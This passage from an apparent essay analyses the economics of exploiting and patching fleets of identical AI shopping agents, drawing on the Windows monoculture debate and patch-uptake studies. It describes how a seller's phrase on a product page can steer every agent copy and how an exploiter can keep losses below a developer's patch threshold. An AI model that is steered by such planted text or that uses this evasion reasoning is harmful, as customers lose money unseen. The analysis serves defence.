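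The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 to 20 percent of the stake across the models, while their mean squared errors all lay between 0.197 and 0.216. A developer that tracked accuracy alone could therefore miss a nearly hundredfold difference in coherence. The guaranteed profit also varied between stock-days. For GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, it was at least 0.1 percent on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 1 percent on six, so a bettor who could choose when to bet would beat the average.

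Andrews and Sarkar also tested the effect of adding a short, irrelevant note from the person asking for the forecast, though only on GPT-OSS-120B. Most of the notes increased incoherence, including one that mentioned a phone battery at 70 percent and one about having had coffee that morning. The biggest increases, up to about tenfold, came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and one in which the person claimed no knowledge of forecasting but reported a gut feeling of 70 percent. If such notes had a similar effect on an agent that placed bets, *g* would depend on what the agent read as well as on the model, and anyone able to add a sentence to that reading could try to raise *g*.

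Nobody could collect these profits, but the lowest can serve as an illustration. Suppose each of a million copies stakes $100 a day and loses 0.2 percent of it, so *l* is 20 cents. The fixed cost *F* is $500,000, the regression costs $1 per copy, and the flawed version has a year left to run. Over that year each copy loses $73.

| Copies | Developer's share | Developer's saving per copy, *s·l·H* | Developer's cost per copy, *r* + *F*/*N* | Does the patch pay? |
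|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | $73.00 | $1.50 | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | $0.73 | $1.50 | No |
| 1,000 | 1 | $73.00 | $501.00 | No |

With 1,000 copies, refusing to patch is cheapest overall, because customers lose $73,000 a year and the patch costs $501,000. With a million copies and a share of one percent, customers lose $73 million a year because the developer won't spend $1.5 million. More copies wouldn't change its decision, because it would save only 73 cents per copy and the regression costs $1 per copy. The developer would patch if its share rose to about 2.1 percent. It would also patch at one percent if it bore only one percent of the regression, because it would then save 72 cents per copy against a fixed cost of 50 cents.

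The loss rate matters just as much. If a stray remark about a gut feeling raised losses tenfold, the developer with a one percent share would save $7.30 per copy and gain by patching. At the least coherent model's loss rate of 20 percent, it would save about $73.

### Where the exploiter has the advantage

Canceling *N* makes the comparison look more even than it is, partly because it leaves out timing. The seller collects from the first day, whereas the developer's savings begin only when the exposure window closes, and a patch can't recover the $2 million already lost. In ordinary software, attackers often have a head start. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) counted 884 vulnerabilities for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. Attackers had exploited 28.96 percent of them on or before the day the flaw's public record was published, up from 23.6 percent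 in the previous year's report.

The seller can also take less per copy to make the exploit last longer. Rearranging the developer's condition shows that patching doesn't pay as long as the daily loss per copy stays below

(*r* + *F*/*N*) / (*s·H*).

For the million-copy fleet with a developer's share of 1, that comes to 0.41 cents a day per copy, or $1.5 million a year across the fleet. With a share of 0.01, it comes to 41 cents a day per copy, or $150 million a year. An exploiter who stayed just under the limit could continue for the whole year, even after the developer had found out. Exploiters don't know the developer's costs, but they can start low and raise the amount gradually.

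Small losses are also hard to detect, although having many copies to compare helps the developer. Suppose each copy's daily spending varies by about $20 for innocent reasons, independently of the other copies. The daily average over a million copies then varies by $20 / √1,000,000, or 2 cents, which is enough to hide a loss of 0.41 cents. Averaged over a hundred days, the variation shrinks to 0.2 cents, and the loss starts to become detectable. A developer with a thousand copies would need a thousand times as long. These figures are optimistic, because changes in market prices would affect many copies at once and make the loss harder to detect.

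There can also be many exploiters, while the fleet has one developer. If fifty sellers each use a different phrase and each stay below the limit, the fleet loses fifty times the tolerated amount, yet no single patch is worth its cost. Only a general fix that removes a cause shared by many exploits would be worth the money. If all fifty use the same phrase, a seller who holds back leaves more for the other forty-nine. Each therefore has reason to take as much as possible, and the losses soon pass the point at which the developer acts. Website hackers seem to show both patterns in turn. *Attributing Hacks* (2016) describes skilled hackers who keep an exploit to themselves while vulnerable sites are plentiful, then sell or publish it when the supply runs low, after which less skilled attackers cause a second wave.

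The developer can benefit from investing in defence before anyone attacks. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) analyses a game in which a defender first commits money to finding flaws before an attack and repairing them after one. The attacker sees this commitment and decides how hard to search for flaws. If the defender is known to repair quickly, the attacker has less to gain and may not search at all. The patch formula above leaves out this benefit because it counts only exploits that already exist.

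Fast patching deters a seller if *N·g·W* is less than *S*. If the search costs $10,000 and the gain is 20 cents per copy per day, a fleet of 1,000 copies deters the seller with any window shorter than 50 days. With a million copies, the developer would have to patch every copy in under 72 minutes. *N* does not cancel here, so a larger fleet is at a disadvantage. Its developer may be unable to stop new exploits and able only to limit how long each one lasts. Majumdar and Chavan find a similar pattern in their numerical experiments, where faster repair can shorten compromises without making them less likely. In some of the cases they analyse, the defender does best to pay for neither discovery nor repair.

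### Splitting the fleet into variants

A developer worried about all this might divide the fleet into *k* variants, so that a trick for one would not work on the others. Suppose that every variant needs its own exploit and its own patch. An exploiter who wants the whole fleet must now pay *k·S*, and the developer must pay *k·F*. The developer's condition becomes

*s·l·H* > *r* + *k·F*/*N*,

while the exploiter will go after a variant only if *N*/*k* copies bring in more than *S*. Splitting therefore raises both sides' costs by the same factor, and the side whose fixed cost is larger relative to its gains gives up first.

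In the running example, with a developer's share of 1, a search cost of $10,000 and a ten-day window, the developer gives up first.

| Variants | Copies in each | Exploiter's profit per variant, patch after 10 days | Developer's gain from patching one variant | Exploiter's profit per variant, no patch for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | $1,990,000 | $71,500,000 | $72,990,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | $190,000 | $6,700,000 | $7,290,000 |
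| 150 | 6,667 | $3,300 | −$20,000 | $477,000 |
| 250 | 4,000 | −$2,000 | −$212,000 | $282,000 |

The developer stops gaining from patches at 144 variants. At 250 variants, therefore, no patch comes and the exploiter makes $282,000 from each variant, although the exploiter would lose money if a patch came after ten days. Splitting the fleet into too many variants can make it more attractive to exploit, because nobody finds it worthwhile to patch such small variants.

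If a search costs $20,000 instead, the exploiter gives up before the developer does. The exploiter stops above 100 variants, while the developer still gains from patching up to 144. A fleet of 120 variants, for example, is therefore safe from a seller who expects a patch within ten days. Whether variety protects a fleet depends on how much a search costs compared with a patch.

The assumption that each variant needs its own exploit and patch may also be wrong. Agents running different models still share many mistakes, as the correlation of 0.40 in the forecasting-market experiments showed. If one phrase works on every variant, the seller pays *S* once, while the developer may have to test and release *k* patches. But if the patch goes into payment software that all the variants use, the developer pays most of *F* only once. If variety is worth having, the copies should differ in the parts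 that attackers probe and share the part where repairs are made.

### How AI is changing both sides' costs

The cost of searching for software flaws is falling quickly. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) analyses the public figures on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic initially gave only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding such flaws. A thousand runs on one project cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The paper takes "several dozen" to mean between 24 and 48, which puts the cost per finding at no more than $417 to $833. In a separate experiment, an earlier Anthropic model produced two crude browser exploits for about $4,000, but they worked only with some of the browser's protections switched off.

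Solving hacking exercises has become even cheaper. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested AI agents on 39 hacking challenges and on investigating recorded break-ins, as a company's security staff would. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 94.1 percent of the challenges at $1.16 per solution. Extra money helped the attackers more than the investigators. Raising the spending limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $0.80 to $2.10 per challenge increased its success rate from 76.1 to 86.4 percent, while doubling its limit on the investigations from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 percent. Defenders still had capable models available, the best of which, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 93.9 percent on the investigations.

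Once an attacker suspects a flaw, much of the remaining work is checking whether it can be exploited. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) studied 300 runs in which an agent hunted for flaws in open-source code. The agent formed 32 hypotheses per run on average, began to verify 24 of them, and abandoned 63 percent of the attempts it started. The paper suggests that defenders add harmless code that looks vulnerable, so that attackers spend effort checking it. These decoys raise *S* without changing the flaw. They would help less against the headphone seller, who can check a phrase by watching one copy shop.

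Searching for flaws has become cheaper, but attacks have not increased to match so far. By July 2026, discoveries of flaws in popular technology products were on course to reach about double the 2025 total, according to Claims Journal's *AI Finding Twice as Many Cyber Flaws in 2026* (2026). Yet VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found first evidence of exploitation for 495 vulnerabilities in the first half of the year, only about 12 percent above the average half-year in 2025. As a proportion of published vulnerabilities, the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4 percent. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI tools. Attackers still choose which flaws to exploit, but they can now act very fast once they have chosen. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) cites a 2026 campaign against PaperCut software in which the attacker used hundreds of AI agents.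 The agents broke into a real system in under four hours and eventually compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

The hardest step for developers has changed since 2025, when it was finding the flaw. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested eight AI agents on 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485. The agents had to find a flaw without being told where it was, exploit one from a description, or patch one from a description. A patch counted only if it stopped a known exploit and the software still passed its other tests. The best agents patched 90 percent of the flaws, but none found more than 12.5 percent unaided. The rewards attached to the flaws the agents patched totaled $69,508, compared with $9,700 for the flaws they found.

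A year later, finding flaws had become easier than fixing them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that about 50 partner organisations had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month. In open-source software, however, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 fixes in the project's public ledger out of 26,153 findings, although Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes. People still have to confirm each finding, report it to the maintainers and review the repair.

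An agent's developer should do better than that, because it doesn't depend on volunteers. Companies using another Anthropic model on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and Anthropic attributed their speed largely to owning the code. Regressions may be the more persistent problem. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 contests in which AI defenders patched 54.3 percent of vulnerabilities while AI attackers gained entry in 28.3 percent. When the defenders also had to keep the service running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

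These are prices for software bugs, and an agent's quirks may cost more or less to find and fix. The direction of change still matters for small fleets, because Carlini and colleagues expect cheaper searches to expose them to attack. In the running example, with no patch for a year, a $10,000 search pays for itself once a fleet has 137 copies, and a $500 search does so at seven. If patching has a fixed cost of $500,000, it doesn't pay until the fleet has 6,944 copies, even for a developer that bears every loss. A fleet large enough to repay the search but smaller than 6,944 copies is therefore worth exploiting but not worth patching. Cutting the fixed cost to $50,000 would lower that upper limit to 694 copies, but it wouldn't help customers whose developer bears one percent of their losses and the full cost of the regression.

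## Judge whether uniform systems are easier to attack or to defend: the software monoculture debate

Security experts argued for years about whether it is safe for nearly everyone to run the same software. The argument intensified in 2003 over Microsoft Windows, which then ran on more than nine in ten personal computers. Critics held that identical computers fail together, while defenders of standardisation replied that they are also easier to repair together. The payoff calculations for exploits and patches include both effects, because the number of copies multiplies both the seller's takings and the savings from a patch. But the Windows debate also covered details that those calculations simplify, such as small differences between machines, owners who never install a patch, and flaws that only an attacker knows about.

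### The case against Windows

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance put whole societies at risk. They said a computer attack can threaten a society either by hitting a unique and indispensable target, such as the computers that handle emergency calls, or by spreading from machine to machine until much of the network is down. A government can protect a unique target by spending enough on it. They worried more about spreading attacks, which they called cascade failures, because these exploit millions of ordinary computers whose owners know little about security.

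Two recent worms, Nimda and Slammer, had spread quickly because computers so often ran the same software. Worms are programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, and a backup machine with the same flaw as the original fails too. Geer and colleagues therefore recommended diversification instead of backups, for the same reason that farmers grow more than one crop.

They also thought that Windows had become too complicated to repair. They estimated that Microsoft's operating systems contained four to six times as much code as competing ones. They assumed that complexity, and with it the number of flaws, grows with the square of the amount of code, which would give Windows 15 to 35 times as many flaws. Nobody had counted the flaws to check this. Beyond a certain complexity, repairing a known flaw tends to create an unknown one. Microsoft had issued 39 mandatory patches in the first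 eight and a half months of 2003. People who didn't understand their computers had given up on keeping pace, as had operators of systems too important to change without long testing. The patch against Slammer was already six months old when the worm struck.

In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), a magazine feature that pairs an essay by Geer with a reply by Dave Aucsmith, Geer compares Windows to a single crop that needs more fertiliser, more pesticide and more watching every year. He expects the upkeep to grow until it is no longer worthwhile. Farmers can delay that point only while they get something for free, such as clean water. For Windows, the free input was the labour of system administrators, which the price of the software did not include.

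The 2003 report proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or a government. Geer later said that an all-Linux world would be just as bad, according to InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*. By then he had lost his job at @stake, a security company that did business with Microsoft. Fisher (2004) reported in *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* that both companies denied Microsoft had any part in the dismissal.

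### What diversity costs

Aucsmith replied that companies standardise for good reasons. One system is cheaper to buy, run and maintain than several, and a company that writes its own applications would have to rewrite them for each system. Airlines don't fly as many types of aircraft as possible just to guard against a design defect grounding one of them. He answered the comparison with nature by arguing that living things differ in their defences but share much of their basic chemistry because it is efficient. Computers can likewise share an operating system and have different firewalls and antivirus programs.

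People who can secure a system are scarce, so this is more than a complaint about budgets. In ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument*, the programmer Mike Gunderloy asked whether a company's staff would do a better job of securing eight different web servers and five databases than one of each. The analyst Michael Gartenberg pointed out that a company with several operating systems has to deal with the security problems of all of them, and the alternatives to Windows had many. Of 29 recent advisories from the Computer Emergency Response Team, which warns the public about software flaws, 16 concerned Linux or other open-source products. So even a company that cared only about security might choose a single system if its staff could learn only one well.

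Continental Airlines considered diversifying its systems in 2003, after the Slammer worm disrupted its operations. It found that it would need specialised staff for each system, its head of information security told eWeek (*IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*).

Geer later conceded much of this. In *The Evolution of Security*, Geer (2007) accepted that a company with identical machines might manage to look after all of them by using automation on an industrial scale. He described the choice as a bet. If no serious attack comes, the company with identical machines wins big and the diverse one has wasted its money, but if one does come, the diverse company survives and the other loses everything.

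### How alike do the machines have to be?

Marcus Ranum, another security expert, denied that Windows was a monoculture. In a passage that Geer quoted to rebut it, Ranum listed what affected the security of his own computer: default settings, patches, firewall rules, browser settings and antivirus software. He argued that few other machines had the same combination, so an attack that worked on one Windows computer could easily fail on the next.

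Some evidence supported Ranum. The Storm worm infected between one and ten million computers out of more than a billion possible victims, or about one percent at most. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who had helped write the 2003 report, later attributed this low rate to the kind of differences Ranum had described.

Geer answered that Ranum had confused a monoculture with a set of clones. The risk depends on whether enough machines share a weakness, and nobody may know that they do until an attack reveals it. As a rough guide to how many is enough, he cited simulations by Sean Gorman of George Mason University, in which outcomes became sharply worse once a single platform made up about 43 percent of the machines communicating with one another. Those simulations concern networks in which infections spread, so we can infer little from them about a seller who deals with each shopping agent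 separately.

Slammer is better evidence for Geer's reply. It disrupted the internet after infecting less than 0.2 percent of the machines on it. The differences Ranum describes can explain why a worm fails to reach most computers, but they are little reassurance if it can disrupt the internet by infecting a few.

### Passing on a cure

Ranum made a better argument in a mailing-list message two weeks after the report appeared. Ranum (2003) wrote that computers can share immunity in a way that animals can't. Once somebody understands an attack, a new firewall rule or antivirus signature can protect machines that have never encountered it. Vaccines do something similar for people, and Geer himself compared patching to vaccination, but nobody can vaccinate a field of potatoes while blight is spreading.

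Gunderloy made the same point with Slammer, writing that its arrival set Microsoft's programmers working around the clock on a patch. But according to the 2003 report, the patch was already six months old when the worm struck. If so, Slammer was a poor example, because the problem was that too few people had installed the patch.

Uniform systems are easier to fix because one patch works on every machine. Scott Charney, then Microsoft's chief security strategist, made a similar argument when he debated Geer at the USENIX computing conference in June 2004. He said that companies that buy from one vendor can roll out patches more easily and save on training, according to Krazit (2004), in *Usenix*. Uniformity also makes monitoring easier, since staff who know one system well are more likely to notice unusual behavior than staff who only partly know five.

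Geer's first answer was that some people never patch, and their infected machines then attack everyone else's. Those who run a different system are safe from that attack. His second answer was that no vendor can patch a flaw that nobody has disclosed, so it is open on every machine that runs the software, not just on those that have missed a patch. Anyone who chooses a monoculture is betting that attackers won't learn of such flaws. Geer suspected that they already had. The Witty worm had appeared less than 48 hours after the flaw it used was disclosed, and had started from over a hundred places at once, which suggested to him that its author had known about the flaw in advance.

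This was largely a prediction when Geer spoke. He said that every global outbreak until then had used flaws that were already public, which supports the patching reply, at least where someone can get the patches installed. VulnCheck's figures for 2025 support Geer, because attackers often exploited a flaw on or before the day its public record appeared.

### Would two systems be enough?

At USENIX, Charney hardly disputed that a monoculture is dangerous, but he argued against diversity as the remedy. If half the world's computers ran Linux and half ran Windows, attackers would write a worm for both, or release two worms at once. They might not even need to attack both systems, given how few machines Slammer had infected. If such a small fraction is enough to cause trouble everywhere, Charney argued, the world would need millions of different systems, and nobody knew how to manage that many.

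The networking expert Scott Bradner (2004) similarly concluded that talk of monoculture dangers, including his own, was accurate but irrelevant. If an organisation used ten operating systems with no code in common, he reasoned, an attack on one would endanger about a tenth of its machines, but it would be next to impossible to find more than three. Different systems can also share weaknesses. The research firm Securosis pointed out in 2010 that some classes of flaw appear in all software, whoever writes it.

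The computer scientist Ed Felten attended the debate and described it in Princeton CITP's *Monoculture Debate*. When the moderator asked for a show of hands, Felten voted for both speakers because he thought Geer was right about the danger and Charney was right that the critics had no compelling remedy. Most of the audience sided with Geer before and after the debate, though he lost some votes during it.

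Geer answered the demand for millions of systems during questions. He suggested using some of the growing power of computers to give every machine its own instruction set, the code used to give a processor its basic commands. Software would then create the variety automatically, so no company would have to train staff on a dozen products.

Schneier changed his emphasis over these years. In 2006 he still thought the world was at greater risk than in 2003. By 2010, his *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* identified three flaws in the original analysis. First, it treated computers as though they were as uniform as the potatoes in the Irish famine, but the Storm worm had shown they were not. Second, it played down the cost of diversity, although one system locked down by experts is far more secure than two set up by less expert staff. Third, it overstated the benefit of adding a second or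 third system. South American farmers grow hundreds of varieties of potato, and by that standard two systems are little better than one. A second system can even make a network less safe, because an attacker can get in through the weaker one.

Schneier still called monoculture dangerous, but he had come to think that maintaining the existing systems mattered more than replacing some of them. He did not address Geer's point about undisclosed flaws, which the quick patches he praised do not protect against.

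### How much one attack destroys, and how good the upkeep is

The two sides were often answering different questions. Geer was mostly asking how much damage a single successful attack can do, while Aucsmith and Charney were asking how well an organisation can maintain its machines. A population of machines can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

In Geer's favourite example from nature, diversity limits the damage from disease but does not keep it out. Most social insects have queens that mate with one male, but a honeybee queen mates with about twelve, which makes her workers genetically diverse. In an experiment he describes, colonies with such queens were just as likely to catch a disease as colonies whose queens had mated once, but they lost fewer workers to it.

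Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, a 2005 article, put numbers on the risk for a company. Suppose that each of its *y* computers has a chance *x* of picking up an infection from outside, and that one infected machine infects all the others. The chance that the company loses every machine is then

1 − (1 − *x*)ʸ.

This reaches 50 percent when *x* is about 1 in 7,200 for 5,000 computers, or about 1 in 144,000 for 100,000 computers.

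Now suppose the company divides its 5,000 computers equally among ten systems and infections can't spread from one system to another. An infection still gets in somewhere half the time, but the average loss falls below 7 percent of the computers because each infection can reach only the 500 that run the same system.

That improvement depends on infections spreading, but the headphone seller's phrase doesn't spread between shopping agents. It sits on a product page and works on every copy that visits. Suppose that attackers have a 50 percent chance of finding an exploit for any given system, no matter how few copies run it, and that success against one system doesn't help them with the others.

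| | One system | Ten systems, infections spread within each | Ten systems, each needs its own exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one system falls | 50% | 50% | 99.9% |
| Average share of copies lost | 50% | 6.7% | 50% |
| Chance of losing every copy | 50% | Practically zero | 0.1% |

Splitting the fleet into variants spreads out the losses from exploits like the headphone seller's, but it doesn't reduce the average loss unless the variants become too small to be worth an attacker's search. Spreading out the losses can still help, because a company may survive ten separate scandals more easily than one that hits all its customers in the same week.

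Which row matters depends on the harm. If one outbreak anywhere can jam the whole network, as Slammer did, the top row matters, and ten systems may be worse than one. A commenter argued this under Felten's post, and Felten agreed that modest diversity might make the network easier to flood with traffic, though probably less vulnerable to an attack that wipes hard disks. Losses from shopping agents add up customer by customer, as losses from wiped disks do, so Charney's example of Slammer is a weak argument against splitting a fleet of these agents.

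The work of maintaining several variants can easily outweigh the benefits of diversity. If sellers find twelve exploits a year against a uniform fleet and the developer stops each one in two days, each copy is exposed for 24 days a year. The developer could instead split the fleet into ten variants, each with its own twelve exploits a year and a small team that needs four days per patch. A single exploit would then reach only a tenth of the customers, but each copy would be exposed for 48 days a year.

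### A uniform system with random differences

In 2007 the US Air Force was about to give its desktop workstations virtually the same operating system and applications, and it asked for advice on the risk. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, contains the findings of the workshop that followed, which he wrote up with Ken Birman, a fellow computer scientist at Cornell. (Fred Schneider is not to be confused with Bruce Schneier.) Birman and Schneider sorted attacks by what they exploit, and found that uniformity affects each kind differently:

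- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how somebody set up a machine. Uniformity helps here, because experts can prepare one configuration with great care and install it everywhere.
- Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself. Uniformity makes these worse, because every machine contains the same errors.
- Trust attacks exploit the fact that machines in the same group trust one another. Here diversity makes things worse, because the attacker can break into whichever machine is weakest and use it to reach the rest.

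They advised the Air Force to go ahead with its monoculture and add automated diversity, in which software randomly changes each machine's copy of a program without affecting what the program does. For example, it might change where the program keeps its data in memory. An attack that relies on finding something at a particular address then usually crashes the program instead of taking it over. Windows Vista already did this for the operating system. Administrators can still manage the machines as one system, even though attackers have to deal with many different versions. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) called combining a monoculture with automated diversity "a very sensible defense".

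The advice rested on a belief that configuration attacks were the most common kind, but the workshop had no data to confirm it. The defence works only with some probability, and for an air force in combat, a software crash can be nearly as bad as a takeover. It doesn't help when an attack uses a program's interface as its designers intended.

This last limit matters most for AI agents. The headphone seller's phrase is ordinary text on a page that the agent is supposed to read, so rearranging the computer's memory wouldn't stop it. A closer equivalent would be to vary what each copy sees without changing the meaning. The developer could shuffle the products or reword their descriptions before the model reads them. Shuffling would keep a seller from exploiting the row bias that Allouah and colleagues found. A failed attack wouldn't crash anything, since the copy would choose as it normally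 does.

But the seller would lose nothing when a phrase failed. If a phrase still worked on one copy in five after the rewording, the seller would still earn a fifth of the money. And no amount of shuffling would stop the fruit trader, whose exploit depends on preferences all the copies share.

### What carries over to copies of one agent

| Premise | Windows computers around 2004 | Copies of one hosted agent |
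|---|---|---|
| Small differences between machines stop many attacks | Often true | Weaker, because the copies share a model and usually a version |
| One patch can protect every machine | Only if millions of owners install it | Stronger, because the developer can install it |
| Attacks spread from machine to machine | True of worms | Not needed, since every copy may read the same page |
| Nobody can patch an undisclosed flaw | True | True, and the losses may look like ordinary purchases |
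| Diversity costs money and skill | Each company pays for its own | The developer pays for the whole fleet |

Ranum's claim that real machines differ is much weaker for copies of an AI agent. Two Windows computers could have different browsers, firewalls and patch levels, but two copies of the shopping agent are the same model reading the same page. Customers' instructions and the agents' memories still vary, but that seldom prevents an attack if every copy responds to the same phrase.

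Ranum's claim that computers can pass on immunity is stronger for hosted agents. In the same message, he argued that computing should move towards services that people rent, with the provider owning the whole system, though he didn't think the world was ready yet and knew the idea would make some people uncomfortable. A hosted shopping agent is such a service. If the developer updates the model on its own servers, patching no longer depends on customers like those in the 2003 report who couldn't or wouldn't do it.

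Central control brings back the other danger in that report, the unique and indispensable target. An attacker who got into the developer's update system could change every copy at once. Geer thought that protecting such targets depended mainly on willingness to pay, which suggests that a fleet has the more manageable problem. But in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (2020), Geer, Jardine and Leverett argued that as the internet concentrates around a few hubs, the risk moves towards those hubs and the total risk to the system grows.

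Geer's point about undisclosed flaws applies fully to agents, and it may be harder to answer for them than it was for Windows. People noticed Slammer because it clogged the network, but when an agent pays a dollar too much for headphones, it looks like an ordinary purchase. In his debate with Geer, Charney said that people who break into systems to read secrets keep quiet about it because they want to go on doing so for a long time. His example was a Soviet spy ring that would have gone unnoticed if somebody had ignored a 75-cent accounting error. The developer of a uniform fleet has an advantage in spotting such small discrepancies because it can compare a million similar accounts.

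Until the developer learns of an exploit, a fleet of identical agents is therefore easier to attack than Windows was, but after that it is easier to defend. Most customers would benefit more from the developer discovering exploits sooner than from splitting the fleet, provided that the developer acts on them.

### What the worms changed

The Windows worms attacked a monoculture on a large scale, but very few customers left. Windows ran on an estimated 97 percent of desktops in both 2003 and 2006. Ten days after the 2003 report, Congress questioned the chief information officer of the US Department of Homeland Security about monoculture, yet the department still ended up with more than 200,000 desktops, all running Microsoft software.

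Microsoft changed much more than the market did. The 2003 report already noted that the company had begun to delay products for security reasons. eWeek reported the view of Gartner analyst John Pescatore that, by 2006, Microsoft's security improvements, predictable update schedule and better patching tools had made it much cheaper to deal with a single platform. Vista's random memory layout put some diversity inside Windows, and Geer claimed "total vindication". In terms of the Price equation, nearly all the change came through updates and almost none through selection between operating systems.

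Charney attributed this to new customer demand for security. As a prosecutor in the early 1990s, he had urged the big vendors to take security seriously, but they told him that the market wanted features and ease of use. Demand had changed by 2004, after worms had disrupted companies such as Continental Airlines. An exploit that costs each customer three cents would not create such demand, because no customer would have a reason to call the vendor.

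## Check how quickly a fix reaches every copy, and what a bad update does

The Slammer worm disrupted the internet six months after Microsoft released a patch, because unpatched machines were still vulnerable. Machines stay exposed until somebody notices the exploit, writes a patch and gets it to them. With ordinary software, that last step often takes weeks or months. A developer that runs its agent on its own servers can deliver a patch to every customer almost immediately, but a faulty update can reach them just as quickly.

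### The half-life of a patch

In the 2004 debate, Geer cited a finding by the security company Qualys that patching follows a half-life curve. In each period of a certain length, half of the machines that are still unpatched get the patch. If that period is *h* days, the fraction still unpatched *t* days after release is

2^(−*t*/*h*).

Adding up this fraction over all the days after release gives the average wait for the patch:

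∫₀^∞ 2^(−*t*/*h*) d*t* = *h* / ln 2 ≈ 1.44*h*.

A half-life of 30 days therefore means an average wait of about 43 days. The average is longer than the half-life because some machines go unpatched for much longer. An eighth are still unpatched after 90 days, and about one in a thousand after 300.

In the earlier example, the headphone seller made $2 million from a million copies before the patch arrived on the tenth day. Suppose the developer still took ten days to write the patch, but customers had to install it themselves, and half of the remaining unpatched copies were updated every 30 days. The average copy would then be exposed for 53 days, and the seller would make $10.7 million. These figures assume that everyone eventually installs the patch. If 5 percent of customers never did, and kept using the flawed version for a year, the average wait after the patch's release would rise from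 43 days to 59.

Real uptake is less regular than the curve. *Impact of Shared Code on Vulnerability Patching* (Dumitraș, 2015) summarises a study by Dumitraș, Nappa and three other researchers of 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten Windows programs on 8.4 million computers. One flaw affected both Adobe Flash Player and Adobe Reader, because Reader included a component for playing Flash files. The Reader patch took 152 days to reach half of the vulnerable computers. Flash patching began six days earlier but soon slowed, picked up after about six weeks, then slowed again. Many owners patched one program and left the same flaw open in the other. Some also had a forgotten old copy of Reader that had come with their printer.

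The same study compared patching with the arrival of exploits for 54 vulnerabilities. On the day of the first recorded exploit, the median share of computers with the patch was at most 14 percent. As Dumitraș notes, this figure measures the opportunity for attacks, and some of the unpatched computers had other defences.

Uptake depends heavily on how much the user has to do. When Thomas Duebendorfer and Stefan Frei compared web browsers in 2009, 97 percent of Chrome users had the newest version within three weeks, because Chrome updated itself without asking. Opera required a full installation, and only 24 percent of its users had the newest version by then. At a constant rate of updating, the share of users on an old version would halve about every 4 days for Chrome and every 53 days for Opera. Organisations still update at a pace closer to Opera's. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches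 found that companies had fully fixed only about 54 percent of the flaws in devices that connect their networks to the internet over the year, with a median time of 32 days.

### When the developer runs the agent

Customers of a hosted agent don't have to install anything, and every copy uses the new version from its next task. Tasks already under way may finish on the old version, so a fix takes minutes or hours to reach every copy.

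Fast delivery doesn't shorten the time before a patch exists, which can be the longer part of the exposure. webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) describes a flaw in cPanel, a program for managing websites. One hosting company had seen attempts to exploit it as early as 23 February 2026, about 64 days before any patch or public warning. If the number of unpatched machines had then halved every 30 days, the average machine would have been exposed for 107 days. Instant delivery would have reduced this to 64 days, and only earlier detection could have reduced it further.

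A change on the developer's servers also misses some copies:

- Pinned versions. Business customers often stay on a dated version of a model so that updates don't upset the software they have built around it. They keep the flaw until they move to a newer version or the developer retires the old one.
- Downloaded weights. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, for anyone to run. These copies are outside the fleet because the developer can't update or recall them. It can only publish better weights and hope that people switch, which brings back the half-life.
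- Fine-tuned derivatives. A patch to the original model doesn't reach the versions that customers have already fine-tuned.
- Customers' own instructions and tools. A rule in the developer's payment software doesn't protect a customer whose agent pays through a different tool. A customer's instruction to "always accept exchanges" could undo a patch against the fruit trader.

The remaining unpatched copies can be worth a lot to the seller. Suppose the developer patches the main version after ten days, but 5 percent of the million copies stay pinned to the old version for another 180 days. At 20 cents a day per copy, the seller makes $1.8 million from those 50,000 copies, nearly as much as the $2 million from the whole fleet before the patch. Adobe's experience suggests that copies may also go unpatched when a developer offers the same model in its own app, in a browser extension and through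 other companies' cloud services. If these have separate update schedules, patching one leaves the others vulnerable.

The developer of a hosted agent can set a date for retiring pinned versions and patch them separately until then. Makers of ordinary software can stop supporting an old version, but people may keep running it. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, which counts servers exposed to two flaws in the programming language PHP, notes that versions 8.1 and older get no official fix.

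### What a patch tells attackers

When a software maker publishes a patch, anyone can compare the new code with the old to see where the flaw was. A skilled attacker can often then work out how to exploit it on machines that don't yet have the patch. Imunify360, a company that protects web servers, considers the public code change alone enough to work out an exploit.

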